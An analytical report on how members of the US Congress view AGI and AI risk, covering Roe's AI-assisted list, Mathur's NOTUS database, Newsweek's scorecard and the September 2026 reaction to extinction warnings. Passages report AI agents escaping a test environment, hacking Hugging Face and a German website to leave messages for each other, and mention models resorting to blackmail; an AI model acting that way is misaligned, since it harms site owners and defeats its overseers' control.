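Roe left 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, out of all the plots because Claude found no substantial quotations from them about AI. The results therefore describe only members whose public comments on AI Claude could find.

Few of those members had made statements taking AGI seriously, and Roe saw no obvious party split among those who had. The existential-risk plot looked "mostly like noise", but most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. Roe found this troubling because productive debate would be even harder if AI safety became partisan.

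Members of both parties usually had China in mind when they talked about AI. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on China.

Roe also thought that moderates might be less concerned about existential risk than members at either end of the spectrum, which would give the plot a U shape. A commenter pointed out that polarization could produce the same shape. Suppose 5 percent of members are very worried regardless of ideology, and Congress has 200 members on the left, 200 on the right and 40 in the middle. The top of the plot would then have ten dots on each side and two in the middle, which looks like a U. Lower down there would be 190 dots on each side and 38 in the middle, but the difference would be harder to see because crowded dots overlap. Roe agreed that this was reasonable and admitted there was no strong evidence for the U, but still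 suspected it was real.

### One list, three party balances

Roe counted "roughly 20" members as AGI-pilled and named 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. The parties had similar numbers of seats, so ten members were about 4 percent of each.

Next to each name, Roe wrote a short verdict on whether the member was also "safety-pilled", meaning concerned about the dangers. The verdicts fall into three groups.

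| Roe's verdict | Republicans | Democrats | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | Josh Hawley, Nathaniel Moran | Don Beyer ("mostly"), Richard Blumenthal, Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu, Brad Sherman, Jill Tokuda, Debbie Wasserman Schultz | Bernie Sanders |
| "Somewhat" or "maybe" safety-minded | Dan Crenshaw, Mike Rounds | Chris Murphy | None |
| Mostly or only concerned about the race with China | Eric Burlison, Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie, Nancy Mace, Pete Ricketts, Bruce Westerman | Elissa Slotkin | None |

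Roe judges that all 21 members take AGI seriously, and the list has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The safety-minded members are two Republicans, eight Democrats and one independent, while those who mostly fear losing to China are six Republicans and one Democrat. A campaigner could therefore truthfully use the list to present a balanced group, a mostly Democratic one or a mostly Republican one, depending on the question.

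The difference between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the 20 party members are in the safety-minded group. If party made no difference, a split of eight to two or wider, in either direction, would happen only about 2 percent of the time. But this calculation assumes the verdicts are accurate, and a judge who read one party's remarks more generously could produce the same gap.

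Some of the verdicts are debatable. Beyer's was "mostly", and Roe noted that Tokuda's rested on very few public statements and that Moran was still very focused on China. Without these three, the safety-minded group would be Hawley, six Democrats and Sanders.

The quotations Roe printed beside the names also vary in strength. For Hawley, a Missouri senator, Roe chose "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanists want to use technology to move beyond human limits, so Hawley is objecting to their values and does not mention a catastrophe. Blumenthal's quotation is that the future is "here and now", which could describe almost any new technology. The verdicts on the two men may rest on better evidence in the published file, but a reader of the post alone couldn't tell.

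Westerman, an Arkansas representative, arguably said more about humanity than Hawley did. He thought "maybe humankind would've been better off" without discovering AI, but added that the discovery couldn't be undone and that it was now a race. Roe called him "not necessarily" safety-minded.

Rounds, a South Dakota senator, warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. Roe rated him only somewhat safety-minded because he talks about dual-use risks, the harmful uses of technology that also has good uses. But a compiler who counted concern about serious misuse would include him. Adding Rounds and Westerman and removing Blumenthal would give four Republicans and seven Democrats, a much weaker Democratic lean.

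The quotations from several Democrats are closer to the fear of losing control. Foster, an Illinois representative, said he had become much more worried over five years because AI algorithms evolve somewhat as living things do, and many of the strategies living things have evolved "are deceptive". Wasserman Schultz, of Florida, said that people who helped create the technology called it an existential threat and that "we might want to listen". The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Beyer's remark about scientists' fears without naming him. Beyer went on to argue that even a one in 1,000 chance of the end of humanity mattered, because "one in a 1000 happens".

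Roe described a pattern among the most worried members under the heading "Those who know the technology fear it". Foster is a physicist and chip designer who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Roe thought Foster understood AI safety better than anyone else in Congress.

But three people are weak evidence for that heading, especially since Roe looked for technical backgrounds among the members who were already strongest on safety. A fair test would start with every technically trained member of Congress and count how many were worried. All three are also Democrats, so these examples cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of party.

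### Errors and missing members

Roe acknowledged that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that much of the project was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code with little inspection. Roe checked every quotation in the post and many in the larger file, and found few invented ones, though Claude had made at least one minor mistake. Roe spot-checked only some of the scores and found those reasonable.

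Readers suggested newer models, a tool for searching Twitter, and a second pass in which fresh copies of the model would look for errors and missed statements. Roe agreed that a second pass would be good and said very little time had gone into choosing the research setup. Roe thought just repeating the scoring with more detailed instructions might give much more useful results.

Another reader praised the project but said it missed some members whose public statements showed they cared a lot about the issue. The reader didn't name them. One possibility is Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican who isn't among the 21. He told a hearing in June 2025 that he was not much reassured about AI models resorting to blackmail.

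His absence may not be an error by Roe's standard, since a member can worry about what AI systems do without ever talking about AGI. But the recount looked for safety-minded members only among those Roe considered AGI-pilled. A search for members concerned about catastrophe could produce other names and a different party balance. Only two of the eleven safety-minded members are Republicans, so even a few missing Republicans would matter.

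A commenter who had recently started working in politics also warned that what members say in public is distinct from what they believe and how they vote. The commenter wrote that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the most influenced by special interests. Every bill has flaws, so a member can sincerely worry about a danger and still find a reason to vote against each bill that addresses it. Roe's procedure collected statements, so it could not detect when members' beliefs or votes differed from what they said.

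### Elissa Slotkin after the list

Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, is the only Democrat Roe listed as AGI-pilled but not safety-pilled. By December 2026 she was calling for a pause on the most advanced AI.

Roe's evidence was a remark Slotkin made after visiting Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States developed the atomic bomb. She felt that AI raised "some of the same fundamental questions that nukes did", such as who should use it and under what rules. The remark comes from a speech in New York, which The Livingston Post's *Slotkin lays out national security vision focused on middle-class priorities* dates to September 2025. The full transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Vision for America's National Security*, shows that Roe's quotation stops just before a sentence about creating a technology that "can become smarter than the humans who are designing it".

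The verdict was still fair at the time. Slotkin then said that America had won its last such race with the Manhattan Project, and offered to work with "anyone who actually wants to win this race". Her office's press release on the speech, *Slotkin Lays Out New Vision for American National Security*, includes the race among its key excerpts but omits the line about machines becoming smarter than people. A simple keyword search for "existential threat" would also have produced a false match, because she used the phrase to describe the shrinking American middle class.

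Two months after Roe's post, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) lists bans on autonomous weapons killing without human authorization, using AI to spy on Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin said America "must win" the AI race against China, and that doing so required limits on military AI.

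In June she told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that these guardrails were in the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill, along with rigorous testing before the military fields an AI system. She wanted a human to remain "the ultimate decision maker". Asked what Democrats should do first if they won a chamber of Congress, she suggested investigating corruption and passing bills that already had support from both parties, such as those on housing, deepfakes and online safety.

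Her earlier bill restricted what the Pentagon could do with AI, but in December she took a much more drastic position and proposed restricting what companies could build. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that in an interview on 6 December she called for the first time for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models. She also wanted to stop the construction of new data centres and the sale of powerful chips to China. The plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights", according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026).

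In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) wanted the government to act "Now. Not in a year or two." Her first step would be the joint committee modelled on the one for atomic energy, which she described in a separate note (Slotkin, 2026) as bipartisan and able to oversee the industry. But she criticised the other party's record, telling Popli that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing."

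Roe's assessment of Slotkin was therefore out of date within eleven months. Moving her to the safety-minded group would make it nine Democrats, two Republicans and Sanders. The move might be questioned, because Popli reports that she presented the plan as a matter of national security, and a ban on selling chips to China fits her earlier concern about the race. That concern is less able to explain the pause, which would hold back American companies too.

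## The June 2026 database of attitudes to AI in Congress

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted members of Congress by their attitude to AI in general. Mathur found a wide gap between the parties, whereas Roe's January list of members who take AGI seriously was split almost evenly between them. Both results can be right because Mathur and Roe used different criteria.

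### How Mathur sorted the members

Mathur collected public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible, and placed each member in one of three categories:

- **Critical:** members who had sponsored a measure for more safeguards or had spoken sceptically about AI. One such measure was the GUARDRAILS Act, which seeks to preserve state regulation of AI. One such statement came from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, who warned that without new rules the executive branch could use AI to "run roughshod" over Americans' privacy.
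- **Positive:** members who had called for deregulation to advance AI. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, had written an article in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure.
- **Mixed:** members who were "truly in the center".

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some members' categories in response. Replies came from fewer than one in five of the members in the database, so most members' categories rest on Mathur's reading of the public record.

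Mathur found enough material to categorise 256 members, slightly less than half of Congress. The article lists 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, which adds up to 255, but the missing member makes little difference to the percentages.

| Party | Members | Critical | Positive | Mixed (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 134 | Nearly 60% | Under 15% | Over 25% |
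| Republicans | 118 | Under 15% | Nearly 70% | Over 15% |

The gap is too large to depend on a few doubtful cases. But it covers only members who had said or proposed something about AI, and people with strong opinions are more likely to do that. The parties may be closer together among the members Mathur could not categorise.

The evidence may also have widened the gap between the parties. Republicans often want easier permits for pipelines and power plants, whatever the electricity is for. A Republican who extends this view to data centres would look positive about AI under Mathur's criteria, even if he had barely thought about the technology. Likewise, a Democrat who generally favours consumer protection could look critical of AI by applying that view to one more industry.

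Mathur called the method "inherently subjective" and warned that very few members support or oppose AI unconditionally. None of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation, and Congress had decided a few AI measures almost unanimously. Even Bernie Sanders, who sponsored a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, had posted that AI was not inherently bad and that the question was "WHO controls it & for what purpose?"

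### What happened when members saw their labels

Mathur's emails prompted anxious calls and messages from the communications staff of Democrats in the "critical" category. The staff said that the word was an oversimplification and that their bosses had nuanced views. Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed".

Dave Min was one of them. Mathur had labelled him critical because he had warned at a roundtable of "a revolution on our hands". His office replied that AI was "unleashing tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways". The reply also mentioned safety concerns and "potentially huge impacts on our workforce", so Min had added praise without withdrawing his warning.

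Only one Democrat objected to being called "positive". The only Republican request for a change came from a staffer who asked Mathur to move a member from "mixed" to "positive".

The dozen relabelled members are about 9 percent of the 134 Democrats, so before the emails nearly 70 percent of Democrats were labelled critical, about the same as the share of Republicans labelled positive. Republicans look more united than Democrats in the final figures almost entirely because of the relabelling.

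Mathur may have judged those dozen Democrats too harshly at first, in which case the emails corrected a mistake. Asking people whether a description of them is accurate is good practice, and Roe's January list would probably have benefited from it. But a communications office is also paid to make a member look good, and this was an election year. Almost any politician asked about AI can name something exciting and something worrying about it. If that is enough to earn a "mixed" label, the category will grow with every reply, while members who ignore the email keep their original label.

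Min made his first statement in a discussion with colleagues, while his office wrote the second knowing that it could change his label. The second may be a more careful account of his position, but it is also a better guide to how he wanted to appear. A compiler could reduce this problem by publishing both the original and revised labels, or by asking for a bill or a vote before changing a label.

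Republican offices could also have asked for a more nuanced label, but none did. Mathur saw "a clear discomfort among some Democrats" about seeming fully opposed to AI, which Republicans did not have about seeming to favour it.

Some members of the Democratic caucus also like using the technology. In April NOTUS reported that Senator Angus King had consulted Claude on his phone during a hearing to get figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. He was wary of the chatbot's analysis, but said of the tool, "I use it all the time."

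### Why this is compatible with concern in both parties

King was also one of the four senators who proposed the 2024 framework on extreme AI risks. Someone can find a chatbot useful for looking up statistics and still want the government to stop people from using a more capable model to make a biological weapon.

A member's general attitude to AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they acknowledge catastrophic risk. Wyden's remark put him among the critics, but he was worried about officials violating people's privacy with AI systems that worked as intended. Nathaniel Moran's call for government to "get out of the way" would suggest a positive label, but at the same 2025 hearing he also voiced a fear of losing control.

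Don Beyer was enthusiastic enough about AI to study it in his seventies, but *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes him saying he does not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

The two sets of numbers are also compatible, since a party that is mostly positive about AI can include a few members who are very worried about it. Roe listed ten Republicans who took AGI seriously. Even if all ten were in Mathur's database and critical of AI, they would be only about 8 percent of its Republicans, which is within the "under 15 percent" that Mathur reported.

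Later in the year Newsweek published an AI Policy Scorecard that separated some of the subjects Mathur had combined. It rated every sitting member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centres. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, the ratings covered 537 members and were based on votes, bill sponsorships and public statements.

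The parties' average scores were close on four of the five subjects, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On the fifth, data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The four close subjects include national security, where the averages were half a point apart, at 4.4 and 3.9.

This suggests that Mathur's single label made the parties look further apart on safety than they were. A member's opinion of data centres could decide the whole label, as it may have done for Lee. However, the two studies also seem to disagree about regulation. Mathur found that Democrats mostly wanted more guardrails and Republicans mostly wanted a hands-off approach, while Newsweek found similar averages for the two parties. This may be partly because Newsweek rated every member, including those who had said little, and their scores may have pulled both averages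 toward the middle. "Safety" could also include anything from protecting children to preventing extinction, so similar scores on it are not direct evidence that the parties agree about catastrophic risk.

A single label can also hide disagreements within a party. In the week before Mathur's article, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that combined national rules for AI developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), also published in the Miami Herald, describes the reaction. A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer refused to support the draft, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, so the two could easily have the same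 label even though they disagreed about that month's main bill. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, supported overriding state laws but was looking to another Republican, Brett Guthrie, for a bill.

### How members and analysts explained the divide

Several members told Mathur that the divide was new. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered the House in 2023, remembered when the parties worked together on AI and Congress saw the technology industry as fairly helpful. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 members from each party to an AI task force, which agreed on 85 recommendations. Beyer called it "a really fun experience". Magaziner said much of that cooperation had "ground to a halt" by June 2026.

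He blamed President Trump, whose hands-off approach, he said, "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican, agreed that the president had been influential but welcomed this, calling Trump the strongest voice for American leadership in AI. Trump had just ordered some more oversight of AI companies, but he generally opposed strict regulation. A Republican who wanted strict regulation would have had to disagree with him publicly.

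Republicans also gave reasons of principle. Tom McClintock of California expected AI to bring a "quantum leap in the quality of life" and thought "the less government is involved in this, the better." Fong said more regulation now would stifle innovation. Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma contrasted his party's interest in building power plants and data centres with some Democrats' concerns about electricity bills and the climate.

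Many Republicans mentioned China. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI an economic and national security issue as well as "a China issue". Concern about China helps explain why Republicans are positive about AI, but it explains less of the difference between the parties, because some Democrats also told Mathur they feared falling behind. Both parties also averaged well above the middle of the scale in Newsweek's national security scores.

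Democrats talked more about people who might lose out. Chellie Pingree of Maine said that members could not just call themselves pro-business if many of their constituents were losing jobs. Greg Landsman of Ohio worried about the concentration of wealth, the cost of data centres, and chatbots saying dangerous things to children.

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought Democrats had strong reasons to go further. He said AI "can be read as an attack on organized labor", one of the party's main interest groups. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, opposed the Trahan–Obernolte draft because it would override state laws. Chen also pointed to the environmental effects of data centres and to the technology companies' visible ties to the Trump administration, which made the companies easy enemies for Democrats.

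Campaign money may explain the anxious emails and why some Democrats held back. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry was spending "a tremendous amount of money" on the elections and that this "obviously affects members of Congress", but he did not connect any member's position to a particular donation. Democrats also told Mathur that they wanted to protect consumers rather than hold back technology companies, which would be reason enough to dislike the word "critical".

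Mathur wondered whether Democrats would become the anti-AI party as confidently as Republicans had become the pro-AI one. Within months, many Democrats had come out against data centres. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres before the midterms. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won Senator Darlene Graham's seat after using the issue to attack Graham, who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry.

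Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that they lost their seats because of their views on AI, since Republicans in general tended to favour data centres and 2026 was a bad year for the party. Voters were less divided on data centres than Congress was. In a March Gallup poll cited by Roll Call, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their own area.

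### Whether the divide depends on who is in power

The parties' positions may partly reflect who controls the government. In the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha described a study of 204 AI bills proposed in Congress between 2021 and 2024. Democrats sponsored about 70 percent of them, and their bills used more positive language about AI than Republicans' bills, which put more emphasis on security and risk.

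A Democrat was president in all four of those years, so this looks like the reverse of what Mathur found under Trump. But the comparison is rough because Ha counted positive and negative words in short summaries of the bills. A bill to fund AI education would probably sound positive even if its sponsor also wanted strict rules for AI companies.

Public opinion followed a similar pattern. The ongoing survey *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024) asks 11 American adults a day whether they support further development of AI. Republicans' average support rose above Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and stayed higher through May 2026. Jones suggests, as a hypothesis for further study, that people may be more supportive of a powerful new technology when their own party is in power.

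Evidence from abroad supports the idea. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used AI models to classify what politicians in 33 national parliaments said about AI and work, drawing on about 1.5 million speeches on all subjects. Governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties were more likely to present it as a threat and favour regulation. This held after allowing for differences between countries, years and types of party.

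But ideology also mattered. Chueri and Törnberg found that the radical left supported restrictions most consistently, while conservative and radical-right parties mostly favoured adoption and investment. In the United States, Democrats were already interested in regulating AI before Trump's second term. Chinnu Parinandi, another political scientist on the Niskanen Center podcast, studied state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and found that Democratic legislators were more interested than Republicans in bills to protect consumers from AI. The parties did not clearly differ on bills to promote economic development.

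## How Congress reacted to the September 2026 extinction warnings

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic prompted dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action on AI. Some had rarely spoken about AI, and several Republicans openly disagreed with President Trump about it. Campaigners had been giving Congress much the same warning for over a year, so the reaction may reflect increased attention to the issue more than a change in members' beliefs.

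### A quiet start to the month

Congress already had evidence that AI agents could escape their developers' control. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. On 4 September Reuters reported an earlier incident, in which OpenAI models broke into a German website and used it to leave messages for each other. Ajeya Cotra, an outside researcher who investigated the Hugging Face hack, said it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

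Few members were paying attention. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and House leaders had come back briefly to pass a funding bill, then cancelled two weeks of sessions so that members could campaign. Bernie Sanders and the House Democrats Greg Casar of Texas and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had each asked for hearings on the hack, and twenty representatives had signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule some. Irwin could not find a committee preparing one, and a staffer said the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

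Members were also occupied with the budget, a war with Iran and re-election, so their silence is only weak evidence that they thought the danger wasn't real.

### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's "hoax" post

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving. Coxon told WPLG that he feared attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons", but that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent scared him most (*Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks*, 2026).

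A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, drew much more attention to the story. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). By Thursday the warnings had 142 million views on X.

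Members of Congress began responding on Wednesday. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, describing a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu promoted the bill he wrote with Nathaniel Moran, which would require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, although he was one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI.

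On Thursday Rozen, a Reuters reporter, listed four Republicans who had called for rules or demanded answers:

- Cruz, who said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat
- Moran, who wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI"
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida representative, who asked Johnson to convene a special session on AI
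- Josh Hawley, who wrote to OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face hack.

Rozen found a broader response than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, though more Democrats than Republicans had joined in. The Democrats included Patty Murray of Washington, the party's senior member on the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Mark Kelly of Arizona, a possible presidential candidate. Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate with each other.

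House Democrats talked mostly about urgency. Johnny Olszewski of Maryland told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency", and Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority in 2027. Greg Landsman said regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with reducing the national debt. Sanders and Casar went furthest, proposing to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which their models become more capable. Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

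On Monday 14 September Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". In another post that day he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that on the same day Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

### The members who responded, by party

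Trump's post made the subject a question of loyalty for Republicans, but more than a dozen of them told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises the interviews. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana made the clearest statement, saying he feared that AI could become "an independent species" and "no longer work for us". Brad Sherman had said something similar in 2007.

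Other Republicans made weaker claims. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax" and pointed to what Anthropic had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina also rejected the word "hoax", and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier". Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about voters rather than about the danger itself.

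This table sorts the members whom these reports name by the strongest thing each said in September.

| Response | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a pause, a ban or an international slowdown | Casar, Khanna, Sanders | None |
| Described rogue AI or a catastrophe | Blumenthal, Lieu, Murphy | Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy |
| Called for action or promoted rules in more general terms | Beyer, Gallego, Jeffries, Kelly, Landsman, Morelle, Murray, Olszewski, Schumer, Trahan | Langworthy, Luna, Moran, Obernolte |
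| Disagreed with Trump's dismissal, without a specific proposal | None | Cramer, Norman, Tillis, Van Drew |
| Doubted the warnings or opposed quick action | One unnamed committee leader | Budd, Johnson, Scott |

The first four rows list 16 people on the Democratic side and 11 Republicans, which makes the reaction look more evenly split between the parties than it was. Republicans are overrepresented because MS NOW sought them out to ask whether they disagreed with Trump, a question reporters had no need to ask Democrats. Solender counted dozens of members calling for urgent action in the first three days, "mostly Democrats, but a handful of Republicans". Even a dozen or so Republicans would be only about 5 percent of the party's 270 members in Congress.

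The parties also wanted different things. No Republican in the table asked for a pause, and when Moran gave his warning, he also said that "we need AI to flourish".

### The leaders who held back

Johnson had the most power to act but did not want to use it. On 13 September he told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted Congress to meet with the AI companies' chief executives instead. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and he scheduled no broad AI bill for those days.

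When reporters asked about Trump's post, Johnson said the president only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But Hubinger had not predicted that everyone would be dead; he had put the chance of extinction at 10 percent. Trump's post was also broader than Johnson's account of it, because it dismissed "all other things bad" that people expected from AI.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress had to "act urgently", but he had not decided whether to create a select committee on AI if his party won. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed one publicly, and Lieu had suggested it to party leaders in private. Some members disliked the idea because a select committee might take work from their own committees.

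Members could support a select committee without believing the warnings. A senior Democrat on an existing committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility, but still wanted a select committee because it could "do that work for me".

### Were the warnings self-interested?

Several Republicans thought the companies were frightening the public for profit. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Cruz complaining on 23 September of "rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means making money by winning favours from government instead of by offering a better product. If a new law required $50 million of safety tests for each model, for example, Anthropic could pay, but a start-up might have to give up, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor.

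Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses asked him to regulate them because they did not want competition. He also objected that nobody with a family should build something they expect to kill their family. Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

The objection about competition is reasonable, and the companies did favour particular kinds of rules. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. The companies' interests are a reason to examine each proposal, but they have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

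Cruz complained of rent-seeking, but two weeks earlier he had called the risks frightening and said he was working on a bill about them. He seems to have believed both. Budd did not dismiss the risks either. He wanted the companies' engineers to focus on safety, but he opposed slowing down while China did not.

Coxon quit, as Scott recommended. Employees who stay have a harder time answering Scott's objection. They might reply that someone less careful would build the technology anyway, but that reasoning also justifies keeping a very well-paid job.

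Some critics on the left were just as suspicious. In the *American Prospect* article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that mass panic is the worst setting for making policy, and that the companies' finances might explain their alarm better than safety concerns do. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending enormous sums to keep up with each other. If the companies slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. Competitors who agree to hold back normally risk breaking antitrust law, but Amodei suggested in his essay that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization" and interpret Amodei's remark that the public needs "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money.

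This account plausibly explains why chief executives might welcome a slowdown, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why the people who started the episode spoke out. Coxon gave up equity shortly before a stock market listing that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Hubinger told potential investors that the company had no plan for controlling its most important future product. OpenAI kept quiet about the German website for weeks, which would be odd if it were trying to profit from fear of its own models.

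The opinions also predated the listing. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. The year before, Amodei had given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly."

The *Prospect* article is subtitled "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Existing laws have a large practical advantage because they were already in force when Congress was about to go home. Regulators can punish a company for deceiving customers or colluding with rivals, and prosecutors can pursue hacking. But these laws mostly penalise harm after it happens. The threat of penalties may deter a company from carelessly exposing customers' data, but it protects much less against a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to prosecute.

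Writers on the left disagreed about this too. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that talk of an apocalypse drew attention away from data centres and military AI while executives got rich. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published the same day, Futrelle (2026) argued that the recent reports were good reasons to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

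Trump expected AI and data centres to do more for the economy than oil or the internet, and he said President Xi would do nothing to hold AI back in China. He was also suspicious of the calls for regulation, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts Cruz's explanation that companies are seeking rules to increase their profits, because rules that bankrupted them could not do that.

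The point about China is stronger. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing down. None replied by his deadline of 22 September, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Trump could cite that silence as proof that a slowdown would be one-sided. Khanna thought it strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the US and Chinese governments, because "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology".

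### The campaign before September

Members who reacted to Coxon may have heard the argument before. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, began briefing congressional offices in mid-2025. By June 2026 it reported giving more than 100 briefings on the risk of extinction to members of Congress and their staff. It did not say how many of these were for members, so most could have been for aides.

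The group had also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. If all of them went to Congress, each voting member would have received about 365, the equivalent of roughly one a day for a year. An office would notice the subject, but the messages alone would be unlikely to convince anyone.

Other campaigners focused on the public. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described him as part of a drive to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilization. He had appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI, and in a documentary trailer that had 5.8 million views.

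Some of these campaigners had argued for years about whether to mention extinction at all. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the advice to talk about job loss or data centres' water use instead. It argues that people are good at spotting dishonesty and that the indirect approach had already backfired. The events of September seem to support speaking openly about extinction, since a blunt statement about everyone dying got far more attention than the summer's careful incident reports.

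The campaign also made its critics suspicious. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI. Readers should know who pays for a warning, but the charge explains some campaigns better than ControlAI's, which proposes a ban that would stop everyone, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence.

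How much the briefings contributed is hard to tell. ControlAI's totals do not identify the members it met, so nobody can use them to check whether those members were more likely to speak up in September. Most members who spoke asked for much less than a ban. The campaign may have made the danger familiar without persuading many people of the remedy, as happened with Sherman and the book he recommended.

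### New belief or old belief?

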